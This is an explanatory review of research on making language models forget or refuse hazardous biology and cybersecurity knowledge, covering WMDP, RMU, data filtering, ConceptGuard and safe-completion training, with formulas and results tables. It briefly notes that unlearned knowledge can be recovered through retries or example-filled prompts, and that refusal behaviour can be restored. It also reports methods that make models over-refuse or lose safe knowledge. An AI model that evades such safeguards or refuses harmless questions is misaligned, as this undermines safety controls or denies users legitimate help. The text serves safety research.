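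The WMDP benchmark divides knowledge into three levels. Textbook facts, such as what mitochondria do, should stay in a model. Instructions for making a weapon are too dangerous to publish. The benchmark tests the expert knowledge in between, which may be a precursor to the dangerous kind, closely related to it, or a component of it. Li and colleagues expect a model that loses this middle level to lose much of the most dangerous level too.

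Li and colleagues left 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive out of the benchmark. Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, scored about the same on these as on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the published questions can stand in for more dangerous ones of the same type, but weaker evidence about what a model could do for an attacker. As they point out, a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

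Li and colleagues also considered how useful the knowledge is when choosing questions. They included 228 questions about viral vectors, modified viruses that carry genes into cells. They accept that viral vectors have major benefits in gene therapy, but they think the public gains little from wide access to the details. A medical student might disagree. In computer security, they mostly chose knowledge used for attack, because removing knowledge used for defence would hurt the people who protect systems. In chemistry, they measured hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove it, because they were unsure that the added safety would justify the damage to the model.

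### RMU and its retain set

To remove knowledge, Li and colleagues needed texts for the model to forget. For biology, they used the research papers that the question writers had worked from. For computer security, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for certain keywords and had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed content about attacks. They kept the passages that scored at least 9. One keyword was *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program unexpected input to find its bugs. Both attackers and developers who want to fix their own software do this.

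They also collected texts for the model to retain, including general biology papers and GitHub passages on subjects such as databases, but ended up using Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. Their method worked better with Wikitext because text too similar to the forget set could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), alters the vectors that a model computes at one of its layers. Let *M*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) be the original model's vector for a token *t*, which is a word or part of a word, and let *M*(*t*) be the edited model's vector. Training minimises

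$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{x_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\|M(t)-c\,u\|^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\|M(t)-M_0(t)\|^2\right]$$

The first term averages over passages *x<sub>f</sub>* from the forget set, each with *L<sub>f</sub>* tokens. The vector *u* is a random vector of length 1, chosen once, and the number *c* sets the length of the target vector, *cu*. The term is small when every token in a hazardous passage has nearly this same meaningless vector. Li and colleagues found that making the tokens' vectors longer stops later layers from processing them properly.

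The second term is the same kind of average over passages *x<sub>r</sub>* from the retain set. It is small when the edited model's vectors match the original's. The weight *α* sets how much this term counts relative to the forgetting term, and was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B.

Neither term defines hazardous knowledge. The method relies on two sets of examples instead, and the formula doesn't cover texts outside them. A virology textbook is in neither the forget set nor Wikitext, but the edit changes weights that the model also uses to process the textbook. The damage depends on how similarly the model represents the textbook and the hazardous papers. The retain set therefore has the same role as a word list in debiasing, and whatever it omits is unprotected, though not necessarily lost.

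The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU is a general test with 57 subjects, and guessing would score 25% on every row.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | After | Yi-34B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
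| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Accuracy on college biology held up fairly well without any protection, but accuracy on virology fell to the level of guessing. This barely changes the overall score, because such a drop in one subject out of 57 lowers the average by less than a percentage point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much, because it cannot determine exactly what to keep when Wikitext is the retain set. They recommend that later methods use the biology and security texts they had set aside.

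They also report that the edited model's vectors for those unused texts stayed about as long as the original's, which they take as a sign that harmless knowledge survived. But they had used keywords to exclude papers on the hazardous topics from the biology texts, so this check could easily miss damage to harmless virology.

Some researchers still use the original set-up. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) uses Wikitext as its retain set and reports higher MMLU scores than RMU as evidence that its method does less damage.

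### Safe questions close to the line

MMLU has few questions about the subjects closest to WMDP. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tried to fill this gap in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. They had the language model GPT-5.2 identify 25 topics in WMDP's biology questions and 25 in its security questions, then write four safe, expert-level questions on each, for a total of 100 per field. The instructions for biology allowed questions about how something works, how it evolved or how to diagnose it, but ruled out protocols for producing or enhancing a pathogen. A human expert checked the security questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

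Diamant and colleagues then tested the version of Zephyr-7B that the developers of RMU had released.

| Test | Biology before | After | Security before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 65.9 | 31.7 | 41.8 | 30.4 |
| Related MMLU subjects | 72.0 | 69.2 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| Safe questions close to the line | 98 | 47 | 96 | 46 |

RMU appeared to do little harm to biology when measured on the related MMLU subjects, but the score on the new questions fell by 51 points. With 100 questions, chance could explain a difference of about ten points, but not 51. A model can therefore keep a stable MMLU score, even in biology, and still lose the safe knowledge closest to the hazardous knowledge that was removed. This result doesn't contradict the finding that RMU lowers WMDP scores.

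Other methods had the same problem. Across five methods and two models, accuracy on the safe questions after unlearning ranged from 26% to 67% in biology and from 25% to 77% in security. The methods with the best scores on the safe questions also removed less of the hazardous knowledge. The one that scored 67%, for example, still answered 46% of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

However, these figures may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The unedited models answered at least 96% of the safe questions correctly, which is surprising for small models on expert-level questions. The questions may contain clues to their answers, as WMDP's do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. An edited model could therefore lose points because it no longer picks up such clues. RMU scores about 31% on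 WMDP, which is lower than a model without the relevant knowledge could score if it could still use the clues. This suggests that RMU disrupts how the model reads these questions as well as what it knows.

Some of the knowledge that seemed lost was still in the models. After unlearning with a method called ELM, Zephyr-7B answered only 28% of the safe biology questions correctly. When the prompt began with other safe questions and their answers, it got 93% right. An ordinary user who asked a single question would still usually get a bad answer.

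### Harmless and hazardous questions together

Some questions do not fit into either set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is about medicine, but the toxin in Botox is also a potential weapon, so it is unclear how a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer.

Their benchmark, BLUR, tests simpler mixtures. In one test, each prompt contains a question from the forget set followed by an unrelated, harmless one. For WMDP, the harmless questions came from a set of 713 on seven college subjects, including astronomy and mathematics. Hu and colleagues scored how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared, in the same order, in the edited model's answer. A score of 1 would mean that all of that answer reappeared.

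Across five unlearning methods, Zephyr-7B scored between 0.19 and 0.33 when the harmless question stood alone, but only between 0.03 and 0.10 when it followed a hazardous one. In one example, an edited model asked about Euler's theorem gave a recognisable answer with some nonsense mixed in. When a question about a virus came first, it gave no information about the theorem.

The test doesn't score the original model on the paired questions. Even an undamaged model might word its answer differently or run out of space when given two questions, so unlearning may not have caused some of the drop. Hu and colleagues also call their measures far from perfect.

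Another of their tests avoids this problem. Building on work by Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues, they replaced wrong answers in MMLU questions with terms that are common in the forget set. In one algebra question, the name of a viral protein replaced a number. The right answer stayed the same, and nobody needs to know any biology to reject the protein. Yet a model edited with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7% accuracy, while models edited with the other methods did about as well as before.

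This result contradicts the idea that RMU leaves distant subjects intact. The model could still do algebra, but only on questions without words from the forget set. This is unsurprising because RMU trains the model to produce the meaningless vector for every token in a hazardous passage, including ordinary technical terms.

The safe questions therefore detect when a model loses harmless knowledge because it resembles hazardous knowledge, and BLUR detects when the loss occurs because hazardous words appear beside the harmless knowledge. Unlike Kale and Harris's benchmark, neither compares a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept.

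### Drawing the line before training

Knowledge that a model has unlearned can often be recovered, for instance by telling the model to try again, as Pan and Wang found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). Developers can instead remove hazardous documents from the training text, but someone must still decide which documents are hazardous.

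O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their filter first searches each document for terms that a language model extracted from WMDP's 24,453 biology papers. If a document contains at least two of these terms, a classifier estimates the probability that it contains hazardous knowledge. They trained the classifier on papers labelled by experts and general text labelled by a language model. EleutherAI confirms in *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, that the papers came from WMDP.

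The strictest version removed every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. Another version used the classifier only in the last stage of training, which covered 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. Both replaced what they removed with other text.

| | No filter | Listed terms only | Classifier in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
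| Documents removed, last stage | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| WMDP biology, without the easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, without a list of options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Without a list of options to compare, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They lost little or no performance on the general tests. The filtered models resisted retraining on hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected after training.

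The filter removed a lot of harmless text. *Pathogen* is one of the listed terms, so a web page about food poisoning could easily contain two listed terms. A third version of the filter removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be hazardous, which were 0.94% of the documents in the main stage. By the classifier's estimate, almost nine-tenths of what the strictest version removed was probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little, and they warn that this may have effects that standard tests miss.

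Those tests also leave out the subjects most at risk. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology to check whether the models kept harmless biology knowledge, but excluded virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Li and colleagues had counted the loss of virology as damage. The filtering results are therefore good evidence that the models kept their knowledge of most subjects, but they don't show how much safe virology the models lost.

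Filtering also reused an existing definition of hazardous knowledge. WMDP's papers supplied the listed terms, many of the classifier's examples and, indirectly, the test questions. If the original experts misjudged what counts as hazardous, the filter would repeat their mistake and the test would not detect it. O'Brien and colleagues say they do not try to settle where the boundary should be.

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models without it (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). According to Blockchain News' *Anthropic Uses Claude 3 Sonnet Small Model to Efficiently Detect and Remove* (2025), the company compared six classifiers and chose one built on a small Claude model. So a language model labelled the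 documents here too.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues report that filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to random guessing, without reducing useful capabilities. An unofficial summary of their post gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The absolute drop was only 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with.

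Developers seldom explain how they filter the training data of the models people use. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that the large AI companies "are incredibly secretive" about this part of their work. Outsiders therefore can't check whether such a filter also removed harmless medical knowledge.

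### Rebuilding harmful knowledge from harmless facts

People who favour removal argue that dangerous expertise is specialised enough to remove without losing much other knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think this works for science because a scientific fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents doesn't learn it. They don't think it works for toxic language, because being abusive requires no precise knowledge, and models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into producing it.

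*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports part of this argument. The study removed individual tokens about medicine, which stood in for a hazardous subject, instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to become as good at medicine as ordinary models. The effect increased with model size. This is strong evidence that filtering can remove a subject, but it doesn't show that the model remains about as useful, since few people would want a general assistant that knew no medicine.

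Critics reply that a model may not need hazardous documents to help someone cause harm. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues argued that models can combine harmless facts for harmful purposes, so removing every fact that could contribute to harm would also destroy many beneficial uses. Stephen Casper, who co-led the filtering study, also co-wrote this paper, so a researcher can take the objection seriously and still think filtering is worthwhile. Anthropic likewise concedes that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

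The filtering study provides some evidence for the critics' view. When the prompt included a passage with the answer to a hazardous question, the filtered models could use it, so they could still understand facts they had lost. This result doesn't show that they could rebuild a missing fact, because the passage supplied it.

Which side is right probably depends on the type of knowledge. Nobody can deduce the result of a particular experiment from a general biology textbook, so a model that never read about it would have to get it from another source. But much of computer security is a skill. More than two-fifths of WMDP's security questions require interpreting code or network data, which ordinary programmers and defenders also do. Li and colleagues accept that removing such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers. The case for removal is therefore stronger for specialised laboratory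 facts than for computer security.

None of these tests measures whether a model that reasons well could work out a missing step. WMDP mainly tests what a model can recall or interpret in a single question, and the models in the filtering study were small and not trained to follow instructions. A model that reasons better could infer more from the harmless facts it keeps, so a filter that works well on a small model could be less protective in a stronger one, even if both started with equally little hazardous knowledge.

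Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virologists, use the original. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving hazardous knowledge out of the model and storing it in a database that the model can search only for trusted users. Either plan would give virologists access to the knowledge, but the developer would have to decide whom to trust.

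## Removing a harmful use while keeping the knowledge

Giving approved virologists a different model from the one the public gets still means sorting knowledge into safe and dangerous. Kale and Harris would instead distinguish between harmful and harmless uses of a concept. Someone who knows how fraudsters win people's trust can use that knowledge to commit fraud or to teach bank staff to spot it. On this view, a model should keep the knowledge but stop helping the fraudster. Narayanan similarly proposed leaving stereotypes in the model.

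### Pairs of harmful and harmless questions

Kale and Harris published their benchmark, ConceptGuard, in August 2026. It has 2,583 pairs of questions and answers covering 68 concepts, most often cybersecurity (302 pairs), social engineering (219) and disinformation (103). In one pair, the harmful question asks for a script that steals users' data, and the harmless one asks how to protect such data. In another, one question asks for a fake news story and the other asks how to recognise one.

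Kale and Harris left most of the choices to a language model. They started with an existing collection of harmful requests and harmful answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each request with a concept that also had harmless uses, and skipped requests that had no such concept. Two graduate students merged narrow concepts into broader ones and discarded doubtful cases, which reduced the labelled requests from 6,732 to 2,583. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless question and answer to match each harmful pair. The students checked about 15% of the labels and 15% of the harmless questions and answers.

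GPT-5's output therefore largely determined what counted as proper use of a concept, and Kale and Harris acknowledge that it leaned towards defence and education. They also left out concepts that are harmful in themselves, such as bioterrorism, so the benchmark covers fraud and disinformation but not the most serious dangers.

They fine-tuned four models on both halves, so that each learned to give the harmful answers too, and then tried to remove the harmful half with four methods. Gradient ascent trains a model to make the harmful answers less probable, here while training on the harmless ones continues. SimNPO also penalises harmful answers, with a formula adapted from preference training. UNDIAL trains a model to match a version of its own predictions in which the harmful words are less likely. RMU, the method from the WMDP study, disrupts the model's internal vectors for harmful text.

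GPT-5.4 then rated the answers from 0 to 1, scoring harmfulness on the harmful questions and helpfulness on the harmless ones. For a model *f* and a concept *c*, contextual separation is the difference between the two average scores, and the overall figure weights each concept by its share *w<sub>c</sub>* of the questions:

$$\text{Sep}(f,c)=\text{Help}_c(f)-\text{Harm}_c(f),\qquad \text{CtxtSep}(f)=\sum_{c}w_c\,\text{Sep}(f,c)$$

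A perfect model would score 1, and one that wrote only nonsense would score about 0. These are the overall figures for three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and one of Llama 3.1:

| | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| After training on both halves | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
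| RMU | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Gradient ascent made the smallest Qwen model nearly useless, with a harm score of 0.07 and a help score of 0.08. RMU did best on three of the four models, but its harm scores, from 0.13 to 0.22, were still about twice those of the original models. All four methods mostly stopped the models from reciting the harmful answers word for word, so testing only recitation would have made the methods look more successful.

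### Training only on harmless answers

Kale and Harris also trained two of the original models in other ways. One version's training data contained only the harmless half, while the other's also included all the harmful requests, each with a brief refusal.

| | Qwen 3B harm | Help | Separation | Llama 8B harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
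| RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Training a model to refuse separated the two uses better than any of the four unlearning methods. The comparison gave refusal training an advantage, because that model was trained on the same harmful requests that the test questions came from. Its lower helpfulness suggests it also refused some harmless questions.

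Kale and Harris take the scores of the models trained only on harmless answers as evidence that better separation is achievable. But those models improved on the originals almost entirely by becoming more helpful, after practising the answers the test required. Their harm scores hardly changed, because the original models rarely gave harmful answers. Nobody removed anything from them, so whatever they had learned about fraud from the web was probably still there. A high separation score therefore doesn't show that a model has lost any knowledge.

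How well a concept was separated depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. In the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the best three concepts under all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the worst three. In Llama, automation was among the worst three under every method, though in Qwen it was among the best three under three of them. A developer therefore can't use the choice of method to control which concepts are separated well. The method still affects the overall score, as the results for gradient ascent show. Small gaps between methods mean little, since Kale and Harris say in one place that they averaged three runs and in another that they did one.

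### Keeping updates away from harmless inputs

Ordinary unlearning can damage a concept's harmless uses because it changes weights that the harmful and harmless uses share. Ronchetti (2026) tries to prevent this in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* by restricting which inputs an edit can affect. This resembles the search for perpendicular signals in debiasing, but it protects the vectors for harmless questions instead of the signal for factual gender.

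The method begins by running 2,076 harmless ConceptGuard questions through the model. At each weight matrix *W* it will edit, it records the input vector *h* for every token and averages the products of each vector with itself:

$$K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}h_t h_t^{\top}$$

It then finds the directions along which these vectors are longest on average, and keeps just enough of them to account for 95% of the average squared length. If the columns of *V* are those directions, the matrix

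$$P=I-VV^{\top}$$

removes from any vector the part that lies along them. An edit Δ*W* then takes the form

$$W'=W+\Delta W\,P$$

For an input made up entirely of protected directions, *Ph* is zero, so *W*′*h* equals *Wh* and the edit has no effect. Ronchetti fits Δ*W* by gradient ascent on 800 passages about computer attacks, taken from WMDP's forget set. A faster version calculates the edit in one step, without training.

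Suppose, to simplify, that harmless questions all produce inputs along (1, 0) and a harmful one produces (0.8, 0.6). The edit can act only on the part (0, 0.6), which is 36% of the harmful vector's squared length. If the harmful question also produced an input along (1, 0), no permitted edit could change the response to it. The method therefore works only if harmful and harmless requests are at least partly separable inside the model.

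Ronchetti found plenty of room for edits, because the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions in the layers he edited. But harmful requests don't necessarily use the remaining dimensions. He describes the boundary between the two kinds of request as a feature of how the questions are written, not something he measured inside the model.

He tested four small models on 519 other pairs, recording whether each model complied with or refused each request. Separation here is the compliance rate on harmless questions minus the compliance rate on harmful ones. The table shows each figure for the trained version before and after the edit.

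| Model | Separation | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.77 → 0.96 | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.01 → 0.00 | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 0.22 → 0.33 | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

After the edit, Qwen complied with 3.9% of harmful requests, down from 22.5%, and still complied with every harmless one. Its knowledge of computer security barely changed. SmolLM almost never refused anything before the edit, and the edit had no useful effect on it. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusals it already tends to give, without erasing the facts. The training text was all about computer attacks, but only about 12% of ConceptGuard's pairs are labelled as cybersecurity, so Qwen must also have begun refusing requests on other subjects,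 which supports this conclusion.

Granite lost hazardous knowledge, but its general knowledge fell even further. It still complied with 99.8% of the harmless questions because that measure counts wrong answers as successes. The protection therefore kept the model answering, but the test doesn't show whether it preserved the knowledge needed to answer well. The one-step version was weaker on all the models that already refused some requests, and in Gemma it reduced separation to 0.59. Ronchetti didn't compare either version with RMU or other published methods.

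### Is it still unlearning?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use "unlearning" only for removing the influence of specified training data, so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. They would not use the word for removing a harmful use while keeping the knowledge. By their definition, a model that has learned to refuse has not unlearned anything, however safe it is. A harmful use is also not a set of training data, so someone has to decide what it covers. For example, "bomb-making" could cover only instructions or also much of chemistry, and Yoon and colleagues regard this choice as a question of policy.

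ConceptGuard partly meets their standard. Its harmful answers are a specified set, and the model trained only on the harmless half shows how a model behaves without them. The goal is to match that model, not to refuse as often as possible. The same comparison cannot be made for knowledge from pre-training, because nobody can list all the web pages that taught a model about fraud.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that later training leaves facts stored in largely the same places but substantially changes the directions inside the model that govern refusal. If so, a developer can make a model less willing to answer without changing what it knows, and an attacker can restore that willingness in the same way.

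Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing disclosure is often enough. A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine refusals with filters and block users who misuse the model. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tries to combine erasure with refusal, because erasure alone tends to produce unstable answers and refusal alone is vulnerable to attack. Its method estimates whether the model still has the relevant knowledge, and the model refuses to answer if it doesn't.

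### When the same answer serves both uses

A stronger objection is that a single answer can serve both uses. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about how human antibodies recognise viruses. Both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may need the answer. The question and answer are the same in both cases, so no boundary based on content can separate the two people.

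*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) adds that the danger of an answer depends on what the user already knows. A person who has found a recipe for a toxic substance elsewhere might need the model only to explain one ordinary step. Unlearning controls what a model contains or produces, but not what people do with an innocuous answer.

The usual reply is that most requests also differ in their stated intent and in how much detail they need. OpenAI relies on both in the training that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. Its earlier model o3 learned mainly when to refuse, and it could refuse a suspicious request but fully answer a neutrally worded one for the same information. The newer training scores the answer instead. If *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, each from 0 to 1, the reward is

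$$r=h\cdot s$$

so a dangerous answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. OpenAI's policy asks whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how thieves steal cars is acceptable, for instance, but practical instructions are not. If a user states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even the overview.

Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5 gave safe answers to ambiguous requests 9 percentage points more often than o3. Among unsafe answers about biological risks, the share that could do moderate or serious harm fell from 42.7% with o3 to 14.7% with GPT-5. However, the two models differ in many ways besides the new training. In a controlled comparison on biology, that training produced more helpful answers than refusal training but only matched it on safety.

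A later test suggests that withholding detail is a weak safeguard by itself. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of requests written with the help of language models. Each set presents the same task with a harmless, ambiguous or malicious purpose. Across 20 models, an automatic grader judged 58% of the high-level answers to ambiguous requests unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers. When a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that, only 19% of the answers were judged unsafe. Models may have given high-level answers mainly to the riskier requests, which would make such answers look worse than they are. Even so, an answer without instructions can reveal a weak point or a strategy.

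The wording of a request is also an unreliable guide. Uppaal and colleagues asked each ambiguous question in five ways, and in about a quarter of cases a model gave safe answers to some versions and unsafe answers to others. A user can also lie about the purpose.

Separating uses works best when the two uses require different answers. A person protecting data doesn't need a script that steals it, and a person learning to recognise fake news doesn't need a new fake story. ConceptGuard consists largely of such cases, so even good results on it would be weak evidence that uses can be separated in the antibody question. The objection holds for that question because both people need the same fact at the same level of detail.

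Wybitul would settle those cases by checking the person, with an identity check for moderately risky subjects and a biosafety certificate for the riskiest. He estimates that even checking every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. But the checks would create records linking people to their questions and could exclude researchers in countries without suitable certificates. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't check who is asking, and has to either remove the fact from everyone's copy, including the vaccine researcher's, or accept that an attacker can have it too.
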